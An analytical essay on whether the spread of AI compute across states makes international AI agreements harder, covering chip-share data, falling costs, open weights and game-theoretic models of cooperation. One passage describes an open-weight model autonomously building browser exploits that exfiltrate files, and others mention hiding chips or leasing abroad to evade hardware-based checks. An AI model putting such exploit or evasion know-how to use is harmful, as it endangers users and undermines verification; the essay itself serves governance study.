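# Does international coordination on responsible AI use become harder as compute spreads to more states?

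## What the argument claims and what it takes for granted

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on large stocks of specialised computer chips, which governments now treat as a strategic asset. The United States, China, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and many others have industrial policies meant to secure a supply, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Governments also discuss AI rules that no state can make work alone, such as caps on the largest systems, safeguards against misuse, limits on weapons, and warnings to one another when something goes wrong. A common view in AI policy is that each new state with substantial AI hardware makes such rules harder to agree on and police.

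The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, encountered one version of this view while surveying American opinion on chip exports. On this view, the United States and China already have reason to cut corners on safety in their race, and exports that bring in a third or fourth competitor would leave everyone less room for testing and guardrails. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty to halt work on AI far more capable than people, lists the spread of hardware among the developments that could make monitoring unworkable if governments wait. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the same point in reverse, that a scheme for checking on the most capable systems needs fewer players to agree because only a few companies have the computing power to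 build them.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Compute, meaning the capacity to run AI calculations, gives a state the power to develop or run risky AI.
2. Compute is spreading to more states.
3. More states with that power means more parties whose consent and compliance an agreement needs.
4. More parties make agreement, monitoring and enforcement harder.

Some of Carnegie's interviewees worry about a race, which is a slightly different problem from the difficulty of negotiating an agreement. More competitors could increase competitive pressure even if nobody negotiated, and a treaty could be hard to negotiate among many states that are not racing. Evidence for one of these effects is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

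### Compute, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's speed with that of an Nvidia H100. Companies install chips by the thousand in data centres. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

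The chips are used for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model, and its size is usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. Training compute for notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023 because more compute reliably improved performance. That reliable improvement is the main support for the premise that compute means power. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips to train. Running a single copy may then take only a few dozen, but serving millions of people takes far more, which is why inference already used most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

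The phrase "develop or run" in the argument covers two capabilities that require very different amounts of compute. A state with a few hundred chips cannot train a frontier model but may be able to run one that someone else has trained.

The price of a given AI capability also falls over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where hardware (*f*ₕ) turns an investment *i* into a budget of operations and algorithms (*f*ₐ) turn that budget into performance *p*. As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance requires less investment, which lets more actors in (the access effect), and a given investment yields more performance, for rich and poor alike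 (the performance effect).

Technical improvements let more states build a model of a given level of danger, even if no chips cross a border. But the number of states at the frontier need not grow, because the largest investors get the same improvements and usually spend more each year. Whether spread matters therefore depends a good deal on whether the danger comes from an absolute level of capability or from whatever the leaders have just built.

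Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, goes further and doubts that compute will remain a good proxy for danger. Models of a given ability are getting smaller, and developers can hide them, improve them cheaply after training, spread the training over scattered machines, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Kembery admits that the timing is unclear and that progress in small models may hit a ceiling. If the objection holds, it weakens the premise that compute confers power, but it doesn't make agreement look any easier. The actors who matter would then include some with hardly any chips, so counting only compute-rich states would miss them.

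### Why chips are a handle for governance

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Large stocks of chips are detectable because they sit in big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable because whoever has them can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces.

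The spread of compute affects concentration most directly, but it can reduce concentration among the states that hold chips without reducing it among suppliers. Holdings become less concentrated as soon as new states build up sizeable stocks. But a new data centre in Riyadh full of Nvidia chips still depends on TSMC and ASML, and the governments with authority over those companies can still hold up the next shipment. Supply becomes less concentrated only when more countries make competitive chips of their own. Sastry and colleagues report a worry that export restrictions push China to do this sooner, though others reply that China was already working towards it.

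Detectability declines more gradually. Satellites can find large data centres, but most of these contain ordinary servers, and an image of the roof does not show what the machines inside are computing. Owners can also put chips underground or inside another industrial site, at extra cost. As more countries host compute, inspectors have more places to search and need permission to enter from more governments. Developers also have more places to rent compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that they can lease capacity in another jurisdiction to get round checks that rely on the location of hardware.

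The spread of compute weakens the other two properties less. A chip in Jakarta is as easy to count as a chip in Texas once an inspector is on site. It is also just as excludable, though a different government may now be able to deny access to it.

### Three ways to have compute

A state can "get" compute in several senses, which much of the discussion doesn't distinguish. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), separate three levels: how much AI compute is located on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside. If Microsoft fills its own data centre in Abu Dhabi with Nvidia chips, the compute is Emirati by territory but American by ownership and chip vendor.

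Counting compute by territory or by vendor can change the answer to whether it is spreading at all. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that the Oxford researchers' later census found AI chips from large cloud providers in 33 countries. By vendor, though, compute is overwhelmingly American, because Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

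International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, apply the second kind of authority to data centres outside the United States and estimate that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. They conclude that building data centres locally does not guarantee sovereignty. If so, much of the apparent spread of compute adds no independent decision-maker, because the US government could in principle regulate an American operator in Abu Dhabi as it does one in Virginia.

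The case for counting by territory depends on what happens in a crisis. Lehdonvirta and colleagues observe that laws aimed at machines in another country are hard to enforce and that the other country may contest them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some of the Americans who want tight export controls fear outright seizure and cite Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal in 1956. But a host that seized a data centre would still have to run it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty (2026)* uses operational control as the test, meaning the ability to observe the system, make decisions and act on them without relying too much on outsiders. Operational control seems the most sensible test of the three premises that mention power or parties, but it is also the hardest to measure.

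The term "compute holder" can mean a state with AI chips on its territory or a state whose companies own chips elsewhere, so anyone counting compute holders has to specify which sense they are using. Neither sense covers remote access, where a customer in one country uses chips in another through the cloud. Most AI development happens on rented chips, so a state can do a lot with compute it does not hold in either sense.

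### What states might agree on, and who has to be in

A necessary party is a state without which an agreement would fail to achieve its purpose, so which states are necessary depends on that purpose.

Limits on large training runs usually rest on a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU (2026)*, a survey of enforcement methods, defines this as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. They consider the participation of the United States and China essential but insufficient. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months, and that if the two countries made a pact without wider enforcement, the next country would probably catch up in a couple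 of years.

The lower a cap on training compute is set, the more states need to be party to it. An H100 performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a thousand chips take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations. A cap at 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 US order, since revoked, required companies to report their training runs, corresponds to a hundred thousand chips running for a month, which far fewer states could obtain.

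The list of countries that matter can also change after an agreement is signed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a scenario in which the NATO states and China agree on a cap, and then a non-signatory that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The quickest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice. That gives members little time to find out that another country matters.

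Safeguards on models already in use are a different problem. While a developer keeps its weights private, its home government can impose safeguards on it, so only the few states that are home to such developers need to agree. After the weights are released or stolen, copies can run almost anywhere on modest hardware, and Sastry and colleagues think it very difficult to find them all. Coordination then depends on how widely ordinary inference capacity has spread, and very little on large training clusters.

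For military uses, the necessary parties to an agreement are the states that might fight each other. A regional limit on armed drones needs two hostile neighbours that have them, even if their chip stocks are small, but may not need a distant country with enormous data centres. Compute is also a poor guide to such systems, because a specialised model can need little of it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the civilian example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at superhuman level but took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider a treaty on all AI development infeasible and would put narrow military systems under separate agreements.

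Sharing information about incidents may require only two states. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies (2026)* argues that partial arrangements, for instance between the United States and Britain, already reduce uncertainty among participants and can widen later. Rivalry still makes states reluctant to reveal weaknesses. But if a new compute holder stays out, the others keep what they have learned, and if it joins, it can report its own incidents. The argument that coordination becomes harder as compute spreads therefore looks weak from the start for this kind of coordination.

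### Consent, compliance and depth

The premise about parties does not distinguish consent from compliance, though an agreement can require a state to comply without needing its consent. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues draft, every country must eventually comply, but an executive council that starts with only the United States and China governs the agreement. The treaty uses benefits such as access to AI infrastructure to bring in other countries, and sanctions if those benefits fail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes that participating countries withhold large quantities of the best chips from states that have not shown they follow safe practices. Under either design, a new holder adds to the work of monitoring without gaining a veto. However, a state that can make its own chips, or buy them from someone outside the arrangement, has less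 reason to accept its terms.

A count of actors can also be too high. *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* describes AI as a problem of many players and reaches a large number by adding together laboratories, companies, universities, nations and open-source communities, even though a university and a nuclear power are not comparable actors. The paper concedes that one model of incentives may not fit them all.

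The depth of an agreement is how much it changes what states do compared with what they would have done without it. Negotiators can nearly always get more signatures by asking for less, so a declaration with a hundred signatories is weak evidence that many states can coordinate. Verification, which is how parties check whether the others comply, matters most when depth is high, because that is when states gain from cheating.

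These distinctions determine what evidence would test each step of the argument. The link from compute to power would gain support if dangerous abilities kept appearing first in the most expensive models and took years to reach cheap ones. A dangerous model trained on a small budget would count against it. The number of countries with some chips is weak evidence of spread, since two countries could hold almost all the chips while thirty others have tiny shares. Evidence of spread therefore has to cover how large each country's share is and in what sense the country "has" it. The claim that each new holder becomes another party to coordinate with needs cases in which a new holder could wreck an agreement, and it fails where a supplier or foreign operator can stop that holder first.

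A fair test of the claim that more parties make everything harder would compare small and large groups whose agreements demand similar amounts of their members. Demanding, well-verified treaties with many members would be evidence against the claim, as would small groups that fail for reasons unrelated to size. The spread of compute should also be compared with the alternative of denying states chips, because those states can still affect coordination. The Carnegie Endowment reports a fear that India and the United Arab Emirates, both tentatively involved in international work on AI safety, would abandon that work if Washington cut their access. Keeping the number of compute holders low may therefore reduce the goodwill that an agreement requires.

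## Measurements of how far compute has spread

The best available data give little sign that countries other than the United States and China hold a growing share of the world's AI chips, as they would if compute were spreading in the way the argument supposes. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts 72% of all AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes for itself, with the remaining 18% in all other countries.

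Epoch released these estimates in October 2026 and derived them from customs records and data on domestic production. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US alone takes over 70% of global AI compute, widening its gap with China"), explains that customs records can be used this way because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. These records follow goods only to a border, so the shares describe territory and don't show who owns or rents the chips. The records may also miss smuggled chips. China's share also depends on the unit. It is about 18% by number of chips, but many of those are weaker models, partly because of US export rules.

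The same article gives the US share of new compute in the first half of 2026 as 78%. That figure is unconfirmed, because Epoch's own summary of the data gives only the total since 2022, and the article wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington. If it is right, the US share in earlier years must have been below 72%, and compute has become more concentrated while many governments were announcing plans to acquire it.

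Ownership has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The 71% covers five companies' chips anywhere in the world, while the 72% above covers all chips in the United States, whoever owns them, so the similarity is a coincidence. *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, leaves out smuggled chips, and counts rented chips under their owners. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it, although Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world total and about equal to China's whole share.

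The largest sites are distributed even more unevenly. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the top 60 in July 2026. Epoch estimates that one of China's largest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the roughly 60 sites on this list, some of them still under construction, account for only about 27% of the world's deployed compute, so they are a poor guide to the rest. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg instead totals the training compute of notable models by the developer's country, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

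By contrast, the census by Oxford researchers found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips good enough for training. The researchers counted cloud regions, which are groups of data centres from which a cloud company sells computing. A region with a few hundred chips adds a country to the list just as one with a hundred thousand does. The count leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. The census can't show how much hardware any country has, and because it is a snapshot, it can't show a trend either.

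### The effective number of holders

One way to reconcile "33 countries" with "72% in one country" is to calculate the effective number of holders. Square each country's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

One way to measure how far compute has spread is to square each country's share, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total. The result, *N*, is 10 if ten countries have 10% each. If one country has 91% and nine others have 1% each, there are still ten holders, but *N* falls to 1.2. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

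Epoch's shares leave 18% to distribute among other countries. Suppose that eighteen countries have 1% each. The squared shares are then 0.5184 for the United States, 0.0100 for China and 0.0018 for the other eighteen combined. They add up to 0.5302, so *N* is about 1.9. Compute in this example is therefore slightly more concentrated among twenty countries than it would be between two countries with equal shares. Dividing the 18% differently would barely change *N*, which would be 1.8 if a single country had all of it and 1.9 if a thousand countries shared it equally.

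Forecasts don't change this picture much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that in 2031 the United States will have a little under 70% of world compute, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else 11%. If the United States has 69%, and the shares of Europe and everyone else are divided among sixteen countries at 1% each, *N* comes to 2.0. The Federal Reserve (2026) also expects the United States to keep its lead while several economies in Asia and the Middle East expand, but it takes its projections from Epoch, so it isn't entirely independent evidence.

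The rise in *N* from 1.9 to 2.0 does not show that compute is forecast to spread, because the two sets of shares use different units. Epoch measures computing power, while Europe 2031 measures gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031 gives China's current share as 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. That 5% is also lower than Epoch's customs-based 10%, which counts compute by territory instead of by owner. Europe 2031's two percentages imply that a watt of Chinese compute does about 40% as much work as a watt elsewhere. If the gap were the same in 2031, its forecast shares would translate into roughly 76% of computing power for the United States and 7% for China. *N* would then be 1.7, meaning compute would be slightly more concentrated than today.

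This forecast is uncertain because Europe 2031 calculates the US share as what remains after estimating the others, and those estimates depend on announced projects that companies may never build. Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious scenario in which Europe triples its share to 15%, mostly by reducing the US share. Even then, *N* would reach only about 2.5, counting Europe as one holder.

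Chip manufacturing does not appear to be spreading either. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

### Which governments have authority over the chips

The figures so far count every chip in a country as that country's own. But Richardson and colleagues attribute 48% of foreign data centres, by investment value, to American operators.

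As a rough calculation, if American companies also ran 48% of the AI compute outside the United States, they would account for 13 of the remaining 28 percentage points, and US law would reach about 85% of the world's AI compute. With China still at 10% and the rest spread among other states, *N* would fall from 1.9 to about 1.35. Investment value is a poor proxy for chips because it includes data centres that do ordinary computing, so the 85% is unreliable, but it does show the direction of the correction.

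A country's companies may hold more positions in the AI supply chain than its territory hosts, or fewer. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, examined 47 countries and territories. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have nine recorded positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies have one, while Vietnam hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips for others. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor location proves that a government is in control.

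American authority over a company doesn't cancel the host country's authority over its data centers, so inspectors of a Microsoft site in Abu Dhabi would still need Emirati visas. The jurisdiction figures therefore suggest that fewer governments are relevant to stopping a dangerous training run than data center locations would indicate, but location is the better guide to which governments would have to admit inspectors.

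It is harder to measure who uses compute than where it is located or who owns it. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of the compute available to China. The rented chips are in other countries, so a count by territory understates how much compute China can use.

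### Small shares of a very large total

A country's share of global compute is the wrong measure for some purposes, such as judging whether it has enough chips for a particular training run. Its stock of chips can grow enormously while its share stays the same.

World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). At that pace, a country that kept a constant 1% share of world capacity for three years would end up with 36 times as much compute, and if its share fell by half, it would still have 18 times as much. Growth has since slowed somewhat. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You).

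Europe 2031 expects the slowdown to continue, mainly because the world can make only so many of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. It still forecasts 370 GW of AI data centres in 2031, against about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The 11% that it assigns to countries outside the United States, China and Europe would be about 41 GW. *The minor holders of 2031 would together have more AI capacity than the whole world had at the start of 2026.*

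Much of that growth is already planned. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of at least 1 GW, which total 5 GW each in the United Arab Emirates and India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 GW in Brazil. The Emirati project alone would equal a sixth of the world's capacity at the start of 2026. Europe 2031 says that multi-gigawatt projects in such countries are more likely to fall through than those in the United States or Europe.

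A country with a one-gigawatt data centre could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked US reporting rule, in three or four days. The same run takes 100,000 H100s about a month. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 900,000 per gigawatt.

The same figures give the share of world compute a country needs to break a cap at that level. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips take about three months to install. A hundred thousand chips is 0.6% of that. If the total then grew 3.3 times a year, that share would fall to 0.2% after one year and 0.06% after two. More countries would pass the threshold every year, even if the effective number of holders stayed at 1.9.

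For a fixed cap on training, the relevant measure is the number of states above the threshold, which rises even if each state's share of compute stays the same. The effective number of states matters more for questions about who leads, who can outbuild everyone else, or whose chips an agreement must cover to include most of the world's AI. Those who argue that the spread of compute makes coordination harder tend to cite the number of countries with data centres, while sceptics tend to cite the American share. Both are partly right, but neither figure shows how many countries could do what an agreement forbids.

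The threshold count may overstate the danger because a country's chips are usually spread across several places, owned by several companies and already in use. According to Epoch AI, even the five AI developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was probably used for things like smaller developers' models and the systems that select what people see on social media. A government that wanted 100,000 chips for a month would have to take them from paying customers, and often from an American owner.

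### Falling costs and who benefits from them

A fixed number of FLOP is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the cost of any given ability keeps falling. An example with invented numbers shows how Pilz and colleagues' access effect and performance effect can happen at once.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today, and better chips and algorithms together cut that cost to a third each year. A leading company spends $1 billion a year on training, a medium-sized state $50 million and a small state $5 million, and these budgets never change. The last three columns show how much training each budget buys, measured by what that training would cost today.

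| Year | Cost of the dangerous ability | Who can afford it | Leader's budget buys | Medium state's budget buys | Small state's budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | Leader | $1 billion | $50 million | $5 million |
| 1 | $33 million | Leader, medium state | $3 billion | $150 million | $15 million |
| 2 | $11 million | Leader, medium state | $9 billion | $450 million | $45 million |
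| 3 | $3.7 million | All three | $27 billion | $1.35 billion | $135 million |

The third column shows the access effect, with the number of actors that have the dangerous ability rising from one to three without any of them spending more. The last three columns show the performance effect. By year 3 the medium state can train a better model than the leader's original one, but the leader is still twenty times ahead. If the leader had also doubled its spending every year, it would be 160 times ahead.

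If the leader's budget is *R* times the follower's and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the follower can match the leader's current model in log *R* / log *r* years. With *r* = 3, the medium state (*R* = 20) needs 2.7 years and the small one (*R* = 200) needs 4.8. The small state has a tenth of the medium state's budget but needs only about two more years. So even a budget gap that looks too large to overcome in any one year gives weak protection against an ability that stays dangerous.

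Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover a dangerous ability first, so it's especially important that they test for it and share what they find. They add that governments can use the delay to prepare defences before the ability becomes common. An agreement might also be made in that interval, while there are still few parties. The length of the interval depends on *r*, which nobody can forecast with much confidence, and on whether followers train their own models at all.

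The example also assumes that more compute always produces more useful ability. If an ability has a ceiling, so that a model ten times as expensive is hardly any more dangerous, the leader's advantage stops mattering once others reach that ceiling. The advantage persists for abilities that keep improving, especially in contests where the better model beats the worse one. A treaty on abilities with a ceiling would gain relevant parties every year, while a treaty on frontier abilities might have the same two or three for a long time.

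### States that never train a model

Most states don't need to train their own models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the formula above no longer applies, because the follower pays only for inference. The delay is then the time until someone releases an open-weight model with the relevant ability. Epoch described the open-weight models of May 2026 as "not too far behind in quality".

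Inference is also getting cheaper quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. Newer hardware is part of the reason. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times in a year in which ordinary computing power grew 2.6 times. Agent capacity grew faster because inference also depends on features such as memory and the connections between chips, which have improved more than raw speed in the newest chips. The buyers of those chips, mostly American companies, benefit first, but lower prices reach anybody who rents computing power.

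The clearest demonstration concerns hacking. When a software company fixes a security flaw, the fix often becomes public before it reaches users, and an attacker can study it to learn what the flaw was. Epoch's researchers gave this task to GLM 5.3, a widely available open-weight model, in an offline test environment. The model compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better instructions might.

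A thousand dollars buys very little compute. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that is about 330 chip-hours, or eight chips for less than two days. Any government can afford that, and so can many criminals. The number of countries with large data centres therefore has almost no bearing on how many actors could buy this much compute.

Bogaart and colleagues treat the result as evidence that advanced hacking ability is spreading, and they expect more attacks of this kind as developers release more capable open-weight models. The test shows what such a model can do, but because it took place offline, it doesn't measure how often attackers already use one this way.

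Compute still limits how much a state can do at once. Stewart reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running worldwide, assuming they use cheap models. If agents were distributed in proportion to compute, a country with 1% of the world's compute could run up to 20 million of them, and a country with eight chips could run a tiny fraction of that. Almost any state could attack one browser, but states with big data centres still have the advantage in attacking thousands of targets at once or using AI across an entire army.

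Open weights therefore greatly increase the number of states that could misuse a powerful model, which supports the argument's concern about misuse. But they weaken its focus on compute, because those states don't have to acquire much of it, and keeping chips from them would accomplish little. The important decision is the developer's earlier choice of whether to publish the weights. As long as nearly all frontier training happens in the United States and China, an agreement about that choice depends far more on those two governments than on the other thirty-one on the Oxford list.

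## What game theory says about adding more states

The argument's last premise, that more parties make agreement, monitoring and enforcement harder, has a long history in economics. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) deals with collective goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who didn't contribute. A lower risk of AI disasters is such a good, because a state that ignores every safety rule still benefits when others follow them. Each state therefore has a reason to free-ride, meaning to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", unless coercion or some special incentive makes members contribute. Elinor Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

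In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) trace the conclusion that larger groups do worse to two effects. In a larger group, one member's failure to contribute makes less difference, and if the members must divide the benefit, each gets a smaller share. The second effect disappears when every member can enjoy the whole benefit, and several economists had already argued that larger groups might do better in that case.

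Esteban and Ray's own model has rival groups competing for a prize, and its results are even less favourable to Olson. Larger groups are more likely to win even a prize that they must divide, provided that each extra unit of effort adds sufficiently more to a member's burden than the last. A burden that grows with the square of effort is enough. One member who supplies ten units then bears a burden of 100, while ten members who supply one unit each bear a total burden of 10. Because the model has rival groups, it fits a coalition of states pressing a holdout better than a worldwide agreement with no opponent.

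Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) applies the problem to states, which have no world government to enforce their promises, and gives more practical reasons why cooperation is harder in larger groups. Negotiators have more interests to discover and reconcile, across 45 pairs of states in a group of ten and 435 in a group of thirty. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot control its own agencies or cannot tell whether others are cheating. Punishment also becomes harder to target. If one of two states breaks a deal, the other can retaliate by breaking it too, which hurts only the offender. In a group of twenty, the same retaliation also hurts the eighteen other members, who may then abandon the deal themselves.

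Much also depends on which game the states are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all would rather everyone cooperated than everyone defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use this game to describe how advocates of racing see the competition to build AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. Two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing increases the risk of catastrophes that would also hit the winner. They allow that racing may make sense against a rival who is certain to race.

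If they are right, the situation is closer to what Oye calls a Stag Hunt, where each player wants to cooperate as long as everyone else does. Trust then becomes harder as the number of players grows. If a state is 90% sure that each other state will cooperate, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 39% sure that nine partners will all cooperate and 5% sure that twenty-nine will.

### A repeated game, step by step

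The Prisoner's Dilemma is the harder case, but when it is repeated, states can make their restraint depend on what others did before. Suppose *n* states each decide every year whether to restrain their AI work. Each state that does so loses *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. Assume *b* is less than *c*, so no state gains from its own restraint alone, and *nb* is more than *c*, so all of them gain if all restrain.

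When all *n* states show restraint, each gets *nb* − *c* that year. A state that cheats while the others show restraint avoids *c* but loses the *b* its own restraint would have brought it, so it gets (*n* − 1)*b*, which is *c* − *b* more. If the game lasted only one year, every state would cheat and get nothing.

Now suppose the states follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: restrain until someone cheats, and after that never restrain again. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on next year compared with this year. Lasting restraint is then worth

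(*nb* − *c*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = (*nb* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*).

Cheating brings (*n* − 1)*b* in the first year and nothing afterwards. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

(*nb* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ (*n* − 1)*b*,

which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (*c* − *b*) / ((*n* − 1)*b*).

The right-hand side is the minimum patience each state needs for the agreement to hold. The table shows this minimum when restraint costs 1, under two assumptions about the benefit.

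| Number of states | Patience needed if each state's restraint gives every state 0.75 | Patience needed if each state's restraint gives 1.5 in total, split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

If each state's restraint gives every state a benefit of 0.75, a state always gains 0.25 by cheating. But if cooperation then collapses, it loses 0.5 a year in a group of two and 6.5 a year in a group of ten, so it has much more to lose in the larger group. If the benefit is instead split among the states, each state loses 0.5 a year from a collapse, however many there are. The gain from cheating rises from 0.25 with two states to 0.85 with ten, because each state gets back a smaller share of what its own restraint produces. Even so, the patience needed to sustain cooperation never exceeds 0.67, so cooperation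 would be only slightly harder for a hundred states than for ten.

The effect of adding states therefore depends on what they share. A lower risk of worldwide catastrophe is mostly a benefit that each state gets in full, since one country's safety does not use up another's. A model in which states split the benefit fits cases where restraint frees up something limited, such as customers or scarce chips, for others to take. It also fits cases where each state's restraint removes a smaller part of the danger as the group grows, even though the state gives up as much as before.

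Agreement can become easier even as the world becomes more dangerous, because these payoffs measure improvement over having no agreement. If *b* stays at 0.75 as states join, each new state must add a danger that its restraint removes. Ten states then have more reason to keep an agreement than two, partly because they would be in more danger without one.

The formula also assumes that the other states notice cheating within a year. If cheating stays hidden for *m* years, the condition becomes *δᵐ* ≥ (*c* − *b*) / ((*n* − 1)*b*). With ten states, a constant benefit of 0.75 and a delay of three years, the patience needed rises from 0.04 to 0.33. Two states need the same patience when they detect cheating within a year, so a larger group can lose its advantage if it takes three times as long to detect cheating. With a split benefit and the same three-year delay, ten states need a patience of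 0.86.

### The smallest group that gains alone

An agreement may not need every state to join. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defines *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. In the game above, *k* is the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*b*. With a benefit of 0.75 for every state, *k* is 2 whether there are two states or two hundred. With the split benefit, *k* is 7 out of ten states and 21 out of thirty.

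Schelling's examples show why *k* can behave so differently. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to make each share of the cost worthwhile, and additional ships that use the light for free do them no harm. For whalers who limit their catch, the number outside the agreement matters most, because enough unrestrained whalers can deplete the stock whatever the others do.

*k* can even rise faster than *n*. Suppose that a harbour clogs when more than 40 ships operate, and that owners who join a scheme run their ships a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 have to join, because their 30 active ships and the 10 outsiders make 40. With 120 owners, all 120 have to join, so adding 20 owners raises the number who must join by 30.

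Two states can usefully exchange warnings about AI incidents even if no others join. A cap on training may fail if outsiders can overtake the members. The same new compute holder could therefore have no effect on a warning exchange but cause a training cap to collapse.

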